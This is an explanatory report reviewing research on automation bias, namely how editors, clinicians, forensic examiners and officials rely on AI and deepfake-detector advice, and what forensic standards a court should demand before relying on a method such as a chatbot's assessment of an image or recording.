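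Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, traced both complacency and automation bias to attention. People have limited attention, and when a machine seems to be handling one task, they give more of it to their other tasks. An editor who is writing a headline while the phone rings could open the search results and still not take in the date beside the matching picture, without being lazy or credulous. If this account is right, people should make more errors when they have more other tasks to do.

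Skitka tried to find out whether people fail to check a computer's answer, or check it and then discount what they see. Two hundred students read about an emergency in an aircraft, a car or a nuclear power plant. In the aircraft, the computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. The students chose between the two sources at various stated levels of reliability, such as 50% for the computer and 80% for the gauges. If they tended to discount other evidence, they should have favoured the computer, but they did not. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), their average scores in the three scenarios were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04.

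Skitka concluded that the students in the flight task had probably failed to look at the gauges. This inference is sensible but indirect, because it rests on written scenarios that had no joystick or time pressure and gave each source's reliability as a number, which editors never get. People who discount contrary evidence at work might not do so on paper. In the car and power plant scenarios, students also tended to side with whichever source recommended action. The wrong instructions in the flight task usually told students to act when the gauges gave no reason to, so some commission errors may reflect a preference for action more than trust in a computer.

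Results from the flight task don't fully fit any of the three explanations. The aided students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right 81% to 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. But among these students, those who thought the aid made them more accurate made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.59), as did those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the task (0.66). They reported these beliefs after the flights, so the correlations can't show whether the beliefs or the errors came first.

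The students who had the aid found the task just as difficult as those without it, reported trying just as hard, and were no better with the joystick, although saving effort and shifting attention both imply that the aid freed up effort or attention. If they paid less attention to the gauges, nothing else visibly improved.

Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it can misdescribe the causes of such errors and lead to the wrong remedy. Managers tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. The editor who never looked for the 2019 original and the editor who saw it but explained it away would publish the same false caption, but a warning not to trust chatbots might help only the second.

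### When people see a deepfake detector's prediction

Matthew Groh and colleagues ran the experiments closest to a newsroom's problem. In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), they showed authentic and fake videos to 15,016 people in two online studies. Participants first judged a video, then saw a leading detection model's estimate of how likely it was to be a deepfake and could revise their answer.

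Seeing the machine's estimate raised people's accuracy from 66% to 73% on average, according to *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), which summarises the results for 9,492 participants. But Groh and colleagues also found that wrong estimates often made people less accurate.

It is less clear whether people and the model together did better than the model alone. *Diverse Misinformation* puts the model's accuracy at 65%, which appears to be its score on unseen videos in an earlier competition. A later reanalysis gives 78% for the videos in Groh's experiment, so a typical participant who saw the model's prediction may have done slightly worse than somebody who copied it. Groh and colleagues nevertheless report that people with access to the predictions beat both unaided people and the model. Their title refers to crowds, so the difference may arise because they scored the pooled answer of many people,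 which is usually better than one person's.

*Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) points out that all 304 paid participants in one of the studies received the model's label, so there was no comparison group without it. Some people might change an answer simply because they are asked again.

Participants in such experiments also know they are looking for fakes. *Diverse Misinformation* found that people who had received no such warning were right only 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. An editor who doesn't suspect a reader's photograph is more like these people than like Groh's participants, and may accept a chatbot's verdict of "genuine" without forming any view of the picture.

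#### People also reject good advice

The reanalysis in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined the answers of Groh's 304 paid participants with nine other datasets, on tasks such as judging news headlines and diagnosing skin lesions. The ten sets contain more than 41,000 decisions, and the AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

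Berger and colleagues analyse this with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one response. Let *H* be the share of correct contrary advice that people adopt, and *F* the share of wrong contrary advice that they adopt. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

- ability to tell good advice from bad: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
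- leaning against advice: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

With *H* at 0.34 and *F* at 0.20, *d′* is about 0.43 and *c* about 0.63. A *d′* of 0.43 is poor, since zero would mean that people could not tell good advice from bad at all. The positive *c* means that people leaned against following the machine, as a general readiness to follow it would make *c* negative. These figures are averages over ten quite different tasks, and this leaning varied a lot between them.

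People judging whether others were lying resisted good advice too. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw the predictions of a model that was right 90% of the time, but were themselves right only 76% of the time. They were too ready to dismiss a confident judgement that somebody was lying. The experiment did not involve pictures, but a "fake" verdict on a picture is also a kind of accusation, so editors might resist it more than they resist "genuine". That would make omission errors more likely than commission errors in which an editor drops a real photograph.

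### Checking claims with ChatGPT

People deferred to language models much more in Si, Goyal and colleagues' *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). In the study, 80 online workers each judged whether 20 factual claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, and half the claims were false. Some workers had no help, some could read passages from Wikipedia, and some saw a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly.

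| Help given | Accuracy overall | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | not compared |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

The explanations were as useful as the passages overall and took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, workers who read its explanation did worse than workers with no help. They spent about as long on its wrong explanations as on its right ones, so they do not seem to have noticed when they needed to be more careful. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others knew nothing about the subject and just trusted ChatGPT.

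The 35% figure overstates the effect of ChatGPT's wrong explanations, because workers without help were right only 49% of the time on the same claims. The explanations therefore account for about 14 percentage points of the errors, and the difficulty of the claims accounts for the rest. The exact figures matter less than the pattern, since each group had only 16 workers and GPT-3.5 is long out of date.

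People followed ChatGPT in Si's experiment, though they had resisted the advice in Berger and colleagues' datasets. Three differences between Si's experiment and Groh's may help explain why. Groh's participants committed to an answer before they saw the model's estimate, while Si's workers read ChatGPT's verdict before answering. Groh's participants could also see the video for themselves, whereas most of Si's workers could not judge an obscure claim from memory. Finally, Groh's model gave only a probability, while ChatGPT gave reasons. Because the experiments differ in all three ways at once, comparing them can't show which difference matters most. An editor who uploads a picture before studying it resembles Si's workers in all three ways.

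### What a chatbot adds to older automation

The monitoring aid in the flight task could only announce events and recommend a button to press. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, argues that language models differ from such systems because they explain their advice fluently, which makes it more credible, and because they advise on every subject in the same voice, so users often have no established way of checking it. Okumura did not test either claim on users, but other researchers have tested the first.

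Fluent explanations increase people's reliance on a machine's answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people relied more on a language model's answers when explanations came with them, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent. Inconsistencies may help a careful reader catch wrong answers to factual questions, but they help less with pictures, because a stock phrase such as "natural textures" contains no contradiction to notice. Berger and colleagues also looked at datasets in which an AI explained its judgement, and found no consistent improvement in people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

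The evidence on citations is less consistent. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' study, participants relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources. But *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 20 students who used Microsoft's Copilot to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Citations made the students trust Copilot's answers without feeling any need to open the links. When they did check, they often went to the same sources as Copilot. The low stakes of these tasks may explain the difference. Citations presumably protect an editor from a wrong answer only if the editor reads the cited pages.

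**The conversational manner** has been tested less on its own. Some of Seymour's students phrased their requests as they would to a person, and often blamed their own wording when Copilot did not return what they wanted. The study did not look at pictures, but an editor who thinks this way might blame a poor answer about a picture on the question and keep rephrasing it until a better answer appears.

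Whether a chatbot warns about weak evidence can also depend on the kind of request. Okumura gave four models statistics that did not justify a causal conclusion. Between 92% and 100% of the answers warned of this when the request was for academic scrutiny, but only 7% to 18% did when it was for practical recommendations. Editors mostly ask practical questions. If the same thing happens with pictures, "Can we run this?" would get fewer caveats than "What can you infer from this image?"

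**Apparent competence at everything** is harder to test, because a fair comparison would need a chatbot that seemed competent at only one thing. Seymour and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people overestimated AI agents and saw them as a single general intelligence, even after evidence to the contrary. The main exception was people who saw a system's weaknesses early and then underestimated it. In both cases, people failed to consider which tasks the system was good at. These findings fit the worry that trust earned on one task spreads to others, but they do not show how often that happens.

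**False beliefs about how a chatbot works** are easy to find in interviews. Seymour's students commonly thought that Copilot would give the same answer if asked the same question later, as long as its sources had not changed. Someone who believes this has no reason to ask twice, but when The Intercept's reporters and Judge Schopf asked again, they found that the answers varied.

The students did not discuss what Copilot can see in a photograph, so evidence on that comes mostly from individual cases, such as Schwartz's and The Intercept's, in which someone mistook generated text for a report from a more reliable source. An editor could easily make the same mistake with camera metadata, which Claude never receives, especially since an ordinary chat window doesn't show what the model has examined.

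### When following the machine is reasonable

Some of what researchers call bias may just be a good policy that occasionally fails. If a tool is right more often than its user and there is no time to check, the user should follow it, and will then make all its mistakes. The user will look gullible to anyone who later judges them by those mistakes alone. Si's workers would have done slightly better by copying ChatGPT every time, since it was right on 78% of the claims and they were right on 74%. The people in the lie-detection experiment would have gained more, going from 76% to about 89%.

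Whether people should defer to a machine depends on the task. *Is this real?*, a comparison of human and machine deepfake detection, found that people performed at chance on pictures of faces, while the software was excellent. On video, people did better than the software, so deferring to it was justified only for the pictures.

Berger and colleagues' model makes the argument exact. Suppose a person working alone is right with probability *p*, a tool is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. The person keeps any answer that the tool agrees with. If it disagrees, the person adopts its answer with probability *H* when it is right and *F* when it is wrong. The person's final accuracy is then:

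*pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*qH*

The terms cover the cases in which both were right from the start, the person rightly resisted, and the person rightly gave way. Members of the public were right about 65% of the time on Tan and colleagues' evidence photographs, so take *p* as 0.65:

| What the person does | Accuracy with a 90% tool | Accuracy with a 60% tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 65% | 65% |
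| Always follows it | 90% | 60% |
| Adopts 34% of correct and 20% of wrong contrary advice | 74% | 67% |

Always following the tool means accepting every wrong answer it gives, yet this produces the best result with the good tool and the worst with the poor one. The number of wrong answers someone accepts is therefore not enough to show bias. The calculation also gives all mistakes equal weight, but an editor may reasonably think it worse to publish a fake than to lose a genuine picture, and so demand more evidence before accepting an answer of "genuine".

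The flight task deals with part of this objection. The students knew that the gauges were always right, so the aid's good average record gave them no reason to follow it when the gauges contradicted it. Skipping the gauges might have been defensible if it had improved their steering, but it did not. The omission errors are easier to excuse, because it can make sense to watch a gauge less closely when an aid announces 94% of the events.

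Groh's design addresses a different part of the question by recording a person's first answer, the model's advice and the person's final answer. This lets an experimenter see who changed their mind and whether they should have. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses his data and treats the person, the model, and the person with the model's advice as three decision-makers with access to the same features of the video. To account for people who would have changed their answer anyway, such an experiment also needs a group who answer twice without advice. The design cannot show what happens when people consult the machine before forming their own view, because everyone must answer on their own first.

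*Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a study of repeated exposure to deepfakes, said in November that controlled experiments must still establish whether detector results and explanations improve people's judgement. It calls for these experiments to measure appropriate reliance as well as accuracy. A newsroom experiment could pair a chatbot's wrong verdict that a picture is authentic with a link to the agency's original photograph, and record which editors open it. Editors who never opened the link would have failed to check, while those who read the page and still ran the picture would have discounted the evidence. Varying the chatbot's accuracy between groups would show whether editors rely on it less when it is less accurate.

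## Do time pressure and expertise change how far professionals rely on a machine?

Professionals rely on a machine somewhat more when time is short, and experienced ones often rely on it less, but both effects are weaker than one might expect. In a 2026 experiment, pathologists abandoned correct judgements for wrong AI advice equally often with and without a time limit. In a study of mammograms, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the images correctly when the suggestion they saw was wrong. Nearly all the evidence comes from medicine, security screening and forensic work. The studies of journalists are small, and no published experiment appears to have tested how judges or lawyers respond to a chatbot's assessment of an exhibit.

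### Minutes in newsrooms, money in courts

An editor checking an unverified video faces a deadline for the next bulletin, and the video keeps spreading in the meantime. The reporter Scott Morgan describes this second pressure in South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*. Morgan was the first reporter to play a game that researchers had designed to study how journalists check suspicious material. In one round, Elon Musk's real Twitter account announced that he was leaving Tesla, and the post drew 3,000 views in 15 minutes while Morgan tried to reach somebody at the company. Morgan held the story but wanted to post a warning that it was unverified. When the account then announced that hackers had taken it over, Morgan guessed correctly that this was true and agreed to publish it, still without having spoken to anyone who could confirm it.

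Judges seldom have to rule on an exhibit within minutes. The pressure in court comes more from crowded schedules and the price of experts, and it is worst for people without lawyers, who may not know how to find or question a forensic examiner. The examiner's fee also doesn't shrink with the size of the claim. If an examiner charges $400 an hour and needs ten hours for a disputed video, paying $4,000 makes sense in a dispute over a house but not over a $3,000 deposit. Cost affects experts too. Charles Ranson, who cross-checked his figures with Copilot in the New York trust case, had skipped his field's standard analysis because it was too expensive. A free chatbot is therefore tempting in small cases even when nobody is in a hurry, and experiments with time limits are a better guide to newsrooms than to courts.

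### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images of stained tissue, which helps a laboratory decide whether it can trust a genetic test on the sample. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI system's prediction on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

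The AI was a working system that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors of its own on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because 25% is the minimum for direct DNA sequencing.

In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, participants crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in the other 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of about 7%. The rate at which experts abandon a correct answer when the AI is wrong must be higher, because the 560 also include estimates where the AI was right or the expert had already made a mistake.

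The AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. No participant estimated the images twice without help, and visual estimates of this kind vary. An expert who answered 27% in the first round might have answered 23% two weeks later without seeing any prediction.

The AI did make the estimates more accurate on average. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it, so hurried experts with the AI were more accurate than unhurried experts without it. An aid can improve the average estimate while moving more cases to the wrong side of a decision threshold than to the right side. Errors of this kind should worry an editor more than the average error, because an editor has to either publish a picture or reject it.

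The countdown did not change the number of reversals, which was 19 out of 280 estimates both with and without it. It did change how far people moved towards the AI. If *I* is a person's first estimate, *A* the AI's prediction and *F* the final estimate, then:

reliance = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

A pathologist who starts at 40%, sees a prediction of 20% and settles on 30% has a reliance score of 0.5, having moved halfway to the prediction. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Among the reversals, the average error was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent.

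The rise in reliance was statistically significant, but the rest of that conclusion is weakly supported. With only 19 reversals in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed an increase of a third. Error sizes also varied so much from case to case that an 8-point gap could be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that they had few cases and that the pressure in a hospital comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a countdown.

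### Why experiments on haste disagree

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 members of the public judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds, answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. When they had less time to look, they relied on the system more and benefited more from it, but they did not accept significantly more of its wrong verdicts. Each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each time limit, which made an increase hard to detect. The photographs were also gone by the time the verdict appeared, so participants could not check it by looking again.

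In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey had people search for target letters in a simulated medical image and tracked their searches through mouse movements. Time pressure hurt the performance of people working alone, but not of people with a highly reliable aid. People searched less when they were hurried and when they had the aid, which suggests that they followed it without checking thoroughly. Even so, people with the aid always did worse than the aid would have done alone.

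The timing of the advice also seems to matter. In related experiments, people inspected X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. The shorter limit hurt those who saw the machine's advice before inspecting the bag, but not those who saw it afterwards. An aid does not always help. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports that people were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), and that accuracy fell from 90.4% to 83.7% under high time pressure.

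Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Reliance can rise without reducing accuracy if the machine is usually right, and a rise in accepted errors is hard to detect if the machine makes few errors. Haste leaves less time to check the machine, but it also worsens a person's own judgement, which makes following the machine more sensible. Suppose an editor judges 85% of pictures correctly in ten minutes but only 60% in one minute, and a tool is right 75% of the time. The editor should overrule the tool when given ten minutes and follow it when given one. Whether greater reliance under pressure does harm therefore depends on how accurate the tool is. In simulated drone searches, hurried operators depended more on an automated aid, which improved results when the aid was reliable and worsened them when it was not.

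This is a problem for newsrooms because editors seldom know how reliable a chatbot is on a given picture. A deadline can also make them consult it more often. In a simulated missile-planning task, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, though how they solved the problem did not clearly change.

### What experience protects against

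The largest drop in accuracy among experts comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

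| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as beginners, but their ratings were still usually wrong. The table does not show how well any of them would have done alone. The drop overstates the harm from a wrong suggestion because part of it is the loss of help from a correct one. A 30 per cent error rate is high for a medical product, though not for a chatbot judging photographs.

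Rosbach and colleagues also found that experience reduced reliance. Across four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15, reliance fell by about 0.06 per band, roughly as much as the countdown raised it. Participants who had been more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt more confident after seeing its prediction had relied on it more. An editor who feels surer of a picture after asking a chatbot may simply have taken that confidence from the chatbot's answer.

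Other medical studies are less encouraging about experience. *AISIM* reports that when all three of an AI tool's top suggestions were wrong, doctors who used the tool had almost four times the odds of giving a diagnosis that matched it. The study found no clear difference between general practitioners, trainee radiologists and specialists, but its estimates for each group were very imprecise. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, clinicians with more years of experience complied more with the AI. With only ten clinicians, this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that seniority makes people sceptical.

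Some professionals rely very little on the machine. In a web-based study of dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right in 1,384 cases. The doctors switched to the right answer in only 139 of these (10%). In another 569 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctors kept the right answer in 487 (86%).

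This is good evidence against a general tendency to obey machines. But the dermatologists gave up a correct answer in 14% of the cases where they should have kept it, slightly more often than they accepted a correction they needed. They generally resisted advice, but were not visibly better at resisting bad advice than good advice. The radiologists may have behaved so differently partly because ten correct suggestions in a row had taught them to trust the system.

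### Fingerprint examiners and the top of the list

Of the professionals researchers have tested in this way, fingerprint examiners do the work closest to that of courts. A computer searches a database for prints similar to one found at a crime scene and returns a ranked list. An examiner then decides whether any of them matches. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, gave 23 examiners 3,680 such lists as part of their normal casework and varied where the matching print appeared in the list.

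The matching print's position on the list affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called it inconclusive. When they wrongly declared a match, they were more likely to choose a print near the top, even if the right one was further down. Dror and Wertheim (2011) add in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* that position mattered most when examiners spent little time on a comparison. This may suggest that haste increases reliance, but reliance could instead cause the haste, since an examiner who already expects a match may stop looking sooner.

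In ordinary work, examiners can reasonably favour the top of the list, because the computer usually ranks the true match first. The habit becomes dangerous when a court treats the examiner's conclusion as a check on the computer, because the ranking has already influenced the examiner. If a judge asked a chatbot about a recording and then listened for the flaws it mentioned, the judge's opinion would be less independent in the same way.

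Dror and Wertheim found that the computer's numerical scores, unlike its ranking, did not affect examiners. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 members of the public a criminal's face next to three possible matches, with confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 assigned at random. People rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the criminal's (4.2 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6 and 3.2), but when they had to name the criminal, they chose the three faces about equally often.

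### Journalists with a deepfake detector

The researchers behind Morgan's game, led by Saniat "John" Sohrawardi at the Rochester Institute of Technology, later ran it with 24 US journalists. *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (University of Mississippi, 2024) describes the results. Each journalist worked through invented breaking-news scenarios, decided how to check a video and whether to publish it, and could use DeFake, a detector the team had built for newsrooms.

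The journalists usually started with traditional checks, such as contacting established sources. They tended to use the detector after they ran into an obstacle, such as a lack of time. They were more thorough when a video could have a large social or political impact. A few relied too much on the detector, especially when its result matched their first impression.

Trying the traditional checks first is good practice, but it also means that journalists can rely most on the detector's score when they have the least to compare it with. If no source answers the phone and the deadline is close, the score may be their only evidence instead of one piece among several.

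A tool's agreement with a professional's first impression is harder to judge. In two later rounds of Morgan's game, DeFake rated the videos as probably fake when Morgan already thought the circumstances seemed wrong. The score was based on the video and the suspicion on its context, so each added information the other lacked. It would still be a mistake to stop checking at that point. A chatbot's agreement may be weaker evidence than DeFake's if the editor asked a leading question.

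Twenty-four people playing a game cannot show how often journalists over-rely on a tool at work. Morgan acknowledged that it was easier to be suspicious in a game that was bound to contain tricks. The sessions are more useful for describing when journalists turn to a detector, and that pattern seems likely to hold in a real newsroom.

Professional fact-checkers describe themselves as cautious about AI. In *From Trust to Truth* (2025), which covers Germany and Ukraine, German fact-checkers call AI a supportive tool, not a decision-maker. They complain that image detectors often give only a probability, when they need evidence they can show the public, such as the exact part of a picture that was altered. These are self-reports, and fact-checkers may behave differently close to a deadline.

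Local reporters seem more willing to let AI do some of the checking. Earlier surveys found that few journalists considered using AI to verify content, but the local reporters in *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026) plan to use it to validate leads and sources because they expect future models to make fewer errors. A small newsroom also has fewer specialists who might notice a mistake.

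A little experimental evidence suggests that journalists respond differently from the public to an AI's help. When 406 online workers and 27 journalists judged possible disinformation with an AI, written explanations improved the online workers' performance but not the journalists'. The journalists may have relied less on the AI's reasoning, but 27 people are too few to be confident of that.

### Officials who did not defer

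The best-known evidence against automation bias in government comes from three Dutch experiments that the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023. They gave participants the same advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert in either of the first two experiments, which tested the public, or in the third, which tested 1,345 civil servants.

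The second experiment did find selective agreement. People were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to such bias because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm on families claiming childcare benefits.

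These results don't rule out over-reliance, because people who follow a machine and an expert equally often may still follow both too much. A judge who trusts a chatbot as much as they would a qualified examiner has no special bias towards machines, but badly overestimates the chatbot's reliability.

### How far the findings carry over

Experience helped the radiologists and pathologists because it was experience of the task itself. They could read a mammogram or estimate the share of tumour cells without the machine, so they had their own answer to defend. *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (2025) points out that most people cannot reliably detect deepfakes. An editor with 20 years' experience may be no better than a trainee at spotting a synthetic face, and legal training does not help a judge do so.

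Editors' relevant expertise is in finding out who took a picture and whether that person is credible, and judges are used to asking how a witness came to have a recording. This expertise should protect them only if they use it, and a confident verdict from a chatbot may lead them to think they don't need to. Results from medicine therefore probably understate how much editors and judges would defer to a chatbot about the image or recording itself, but offer little guidance on whether they would still check where it came from.

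The students in the flight simulator overlooked gauges in plain view. An editor's other evidence, such as a caption, a witness or a reverse image search, is seldom even on the screen, so it may be easier to miss. It can also mislead, unlike the gauges, which were always right.

The fingerprint results apply best to forensic laboratories, where trained staff check a computer's suggestions in routine work. They apply less well to chatbots, because an examiner can always compare the two prints, while an editor told by a chatbot that a picture's "lighting is consistent" has nothing to check that claim against.

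Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate reliance, because mistakes in them have no real consequences. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a set of face-matching experiments, found a steep drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong, but notes that participants had little incentive to look harder. The journalists' extra care with high-impact videos suggests that stakes affect reliance. However, a chatbot's fluent prose may be more persuasive than the labels and numbers used in most of these studies, which would make reliance greater than they found.

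A newsroom experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning working editors five minutes or an hour for each decision and recording which of them looked for the picture's original. Some would see a chatbot's verdict before they looked at the picture, some afterwards and some not at all.

Such an experiment would have to be larger than those so far. If editors accepted 20% of wrong verdicts when they had an hour and 30% when they had five minutes, the experimenters would need about 290 wrong verdicts under each time limit to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each editor saw four, they would need at least 73 editors per time limit, and probably more, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

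A version for judges would vary an examiner's fee instead of the time available. Each judge would receive a disputed recording, a free chatbot verdict that was sometimes wrong, and a limited budget they could use to pay the examiner. The results would show at what fee judges start to treat the chatbot's verdict as good enough.

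## What must a forensic method show before a court relies on it?

Before a court relies on a forensic method, someone should be able to show how often it is wrong on material like the exhibit, whether another examiner would get the same result, and whether this examiner applied it competently. Forensic scientists call for all three, but courts often accept less. In the United States, what courts accept depends partly on whether the evidence comes from an expert or an ordinary witness. A chatbot's assessment of a recording fails most of the scientific requirements but could still reach a courtroom in several ways.

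### Tests on known samples

*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a 2016 report by a panel of scientific advisers to the US president, is the best-known statement of the scientific requirements. It covers methods that compare features, such as fingerprints or marks on bullets. It does not cover image authentication, but its reasoning applies to any method that relies on a judgement nobody can fully explain.

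The advisers divided validity into two parts. A method has foundational validity if tests show that it is repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result from the same sample), reproducible (different examiners get the same result) and accurate, all at measured rates. It has validity as applied if the examiner in the case can use the method reliably and did so. In the advisers' view, years of experience cannot replace either kind of validity.

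For methods that depend on judgement, the advisers wanted "black-box" studies, in which researchers give many examiners samples of known origin and count their mistakes. The researchers do not need to know how examiners reach their answers, so the same design would work for a chatbot.

The advisers also wanted courts to hear how high the error rate might plausibly be, since a small study can find a low rate by chance. In one fingerprint study, examiners wrongly declared a match about once in 604 comparisons, but the true rate could have been as high as 1 in 306. In another, the observed rate was 1 in 24, and the true rate could have been as high as 1 in 18.

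The upper limit is easy to calculate for a tool that judges photographs. If it raises no false alarms on *n* genuine photographs, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

None of the four models in Tan and colleagues' test called any of the 200 real photographs fake, but with only 200 photographs, each model's true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol called one of 66 real portraits fake, a rate of 1.5%, but with so few portraits its true rate could be as high as about 7%. At 7%, its likelihood ratio would fall from almost 60 to about 13.

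These limits account only for chance, not for differences between the exhibit and the test material, which are often the bigger problem. EconoTimes' *Grossman Says Court AI Tool Failed to Produce Useful Results* describes a Canadian research team's tool for assessing court evidence. The tool did better in the laboratory than in two real-world attempts, where its algorithms did not agree with each other well enough to be useful.

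In 2021 the US Department of Justice disputed the advisers' standard, arguing that research other than black-box studies can also validate a method that depends on judgement. This is a serious objection for fingerprint examiners, who have a century of practice and several kinds of study behind them. It helps the case for chatbots much less, because nobody has validated one for court use by any other means.

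Lawyers use "reliable" to mean trustworthy, while scientists use it to mean consistent, which causes some confusion. EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* compares a method that is consistent but invalid to someone who keeps shooting at the same wrong spot. For example, a chatbot that calls every photograph real is consistent, but it misses every fake.

### How an examiner authenticates a recording

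Laboratory standards put these principles into practice. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires validated methods, competent staff and records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work. ISO 21043, a newer series written for forensic science, gained parts on analysis, interpretation and reporting in 2025. Accreditation under such standards gives the opposing party methods and records to inspect, though it does not prove that a particular result is right.

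Two bodies publish guidance on authenticating images: the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) in the United States and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), which issued a manual on the subject in 2021. Suppose that a prosecutor has a doorbell video of an assault and the defendant claims that somebody altered it. An examination in line with the guidance would go roughly as follows:

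1. The examiner obtains the original file, or the closest available copy, and computes a hash, a short code that would change if anybody altered the file.
2. The examiner writes down the competing explanations. Here they might be that the doorbell recorded the clip as it stands, or that someone edited it and exported it again.
3. The examiner makes test recordings on the same model of doorbell and compares their file structure, metadata and compression with those of the disputed clip.
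4. The examiner studies the picture itself, including its noise pattern, its shadows and the continuity between frames.
5. A second examiner reviews the work, and the report states its limits.

Much of this work depends on the file and its history, so a chatbot that receives only a reduced copy of the picture cannot do it. The third step also requires the right doorbell.

The examiner should then report how strongly the findings support one explanation over the other. Suppose the clip's structure matches the test recordings, as it would for 95% of unaltered clips and 2% of edited ones. The match is 47.5 times as probable if the clip is unaltered as it is if the clip was edited. The scale in ENFSI's guideline on reporting counts a ratio between 10 and 100 as "moderate support". A ratio of 9, like that of the 90% checker in the earlier newsroom example, would count only as weak support.

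The examiner leaves it to the court to decide whether the clip is genuine, because that depends on everything else in the case, such as whether the homeowner had a motive to edit it. Maura Grossman, a University of Waterloo researcher who works on AI evidence, told Thomson Reuters that even human experts can give only probabilities about authenticity. A plain "yes, this is real" from any source should therefore make a judge more suspicious.

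### The low bar of Rule 901

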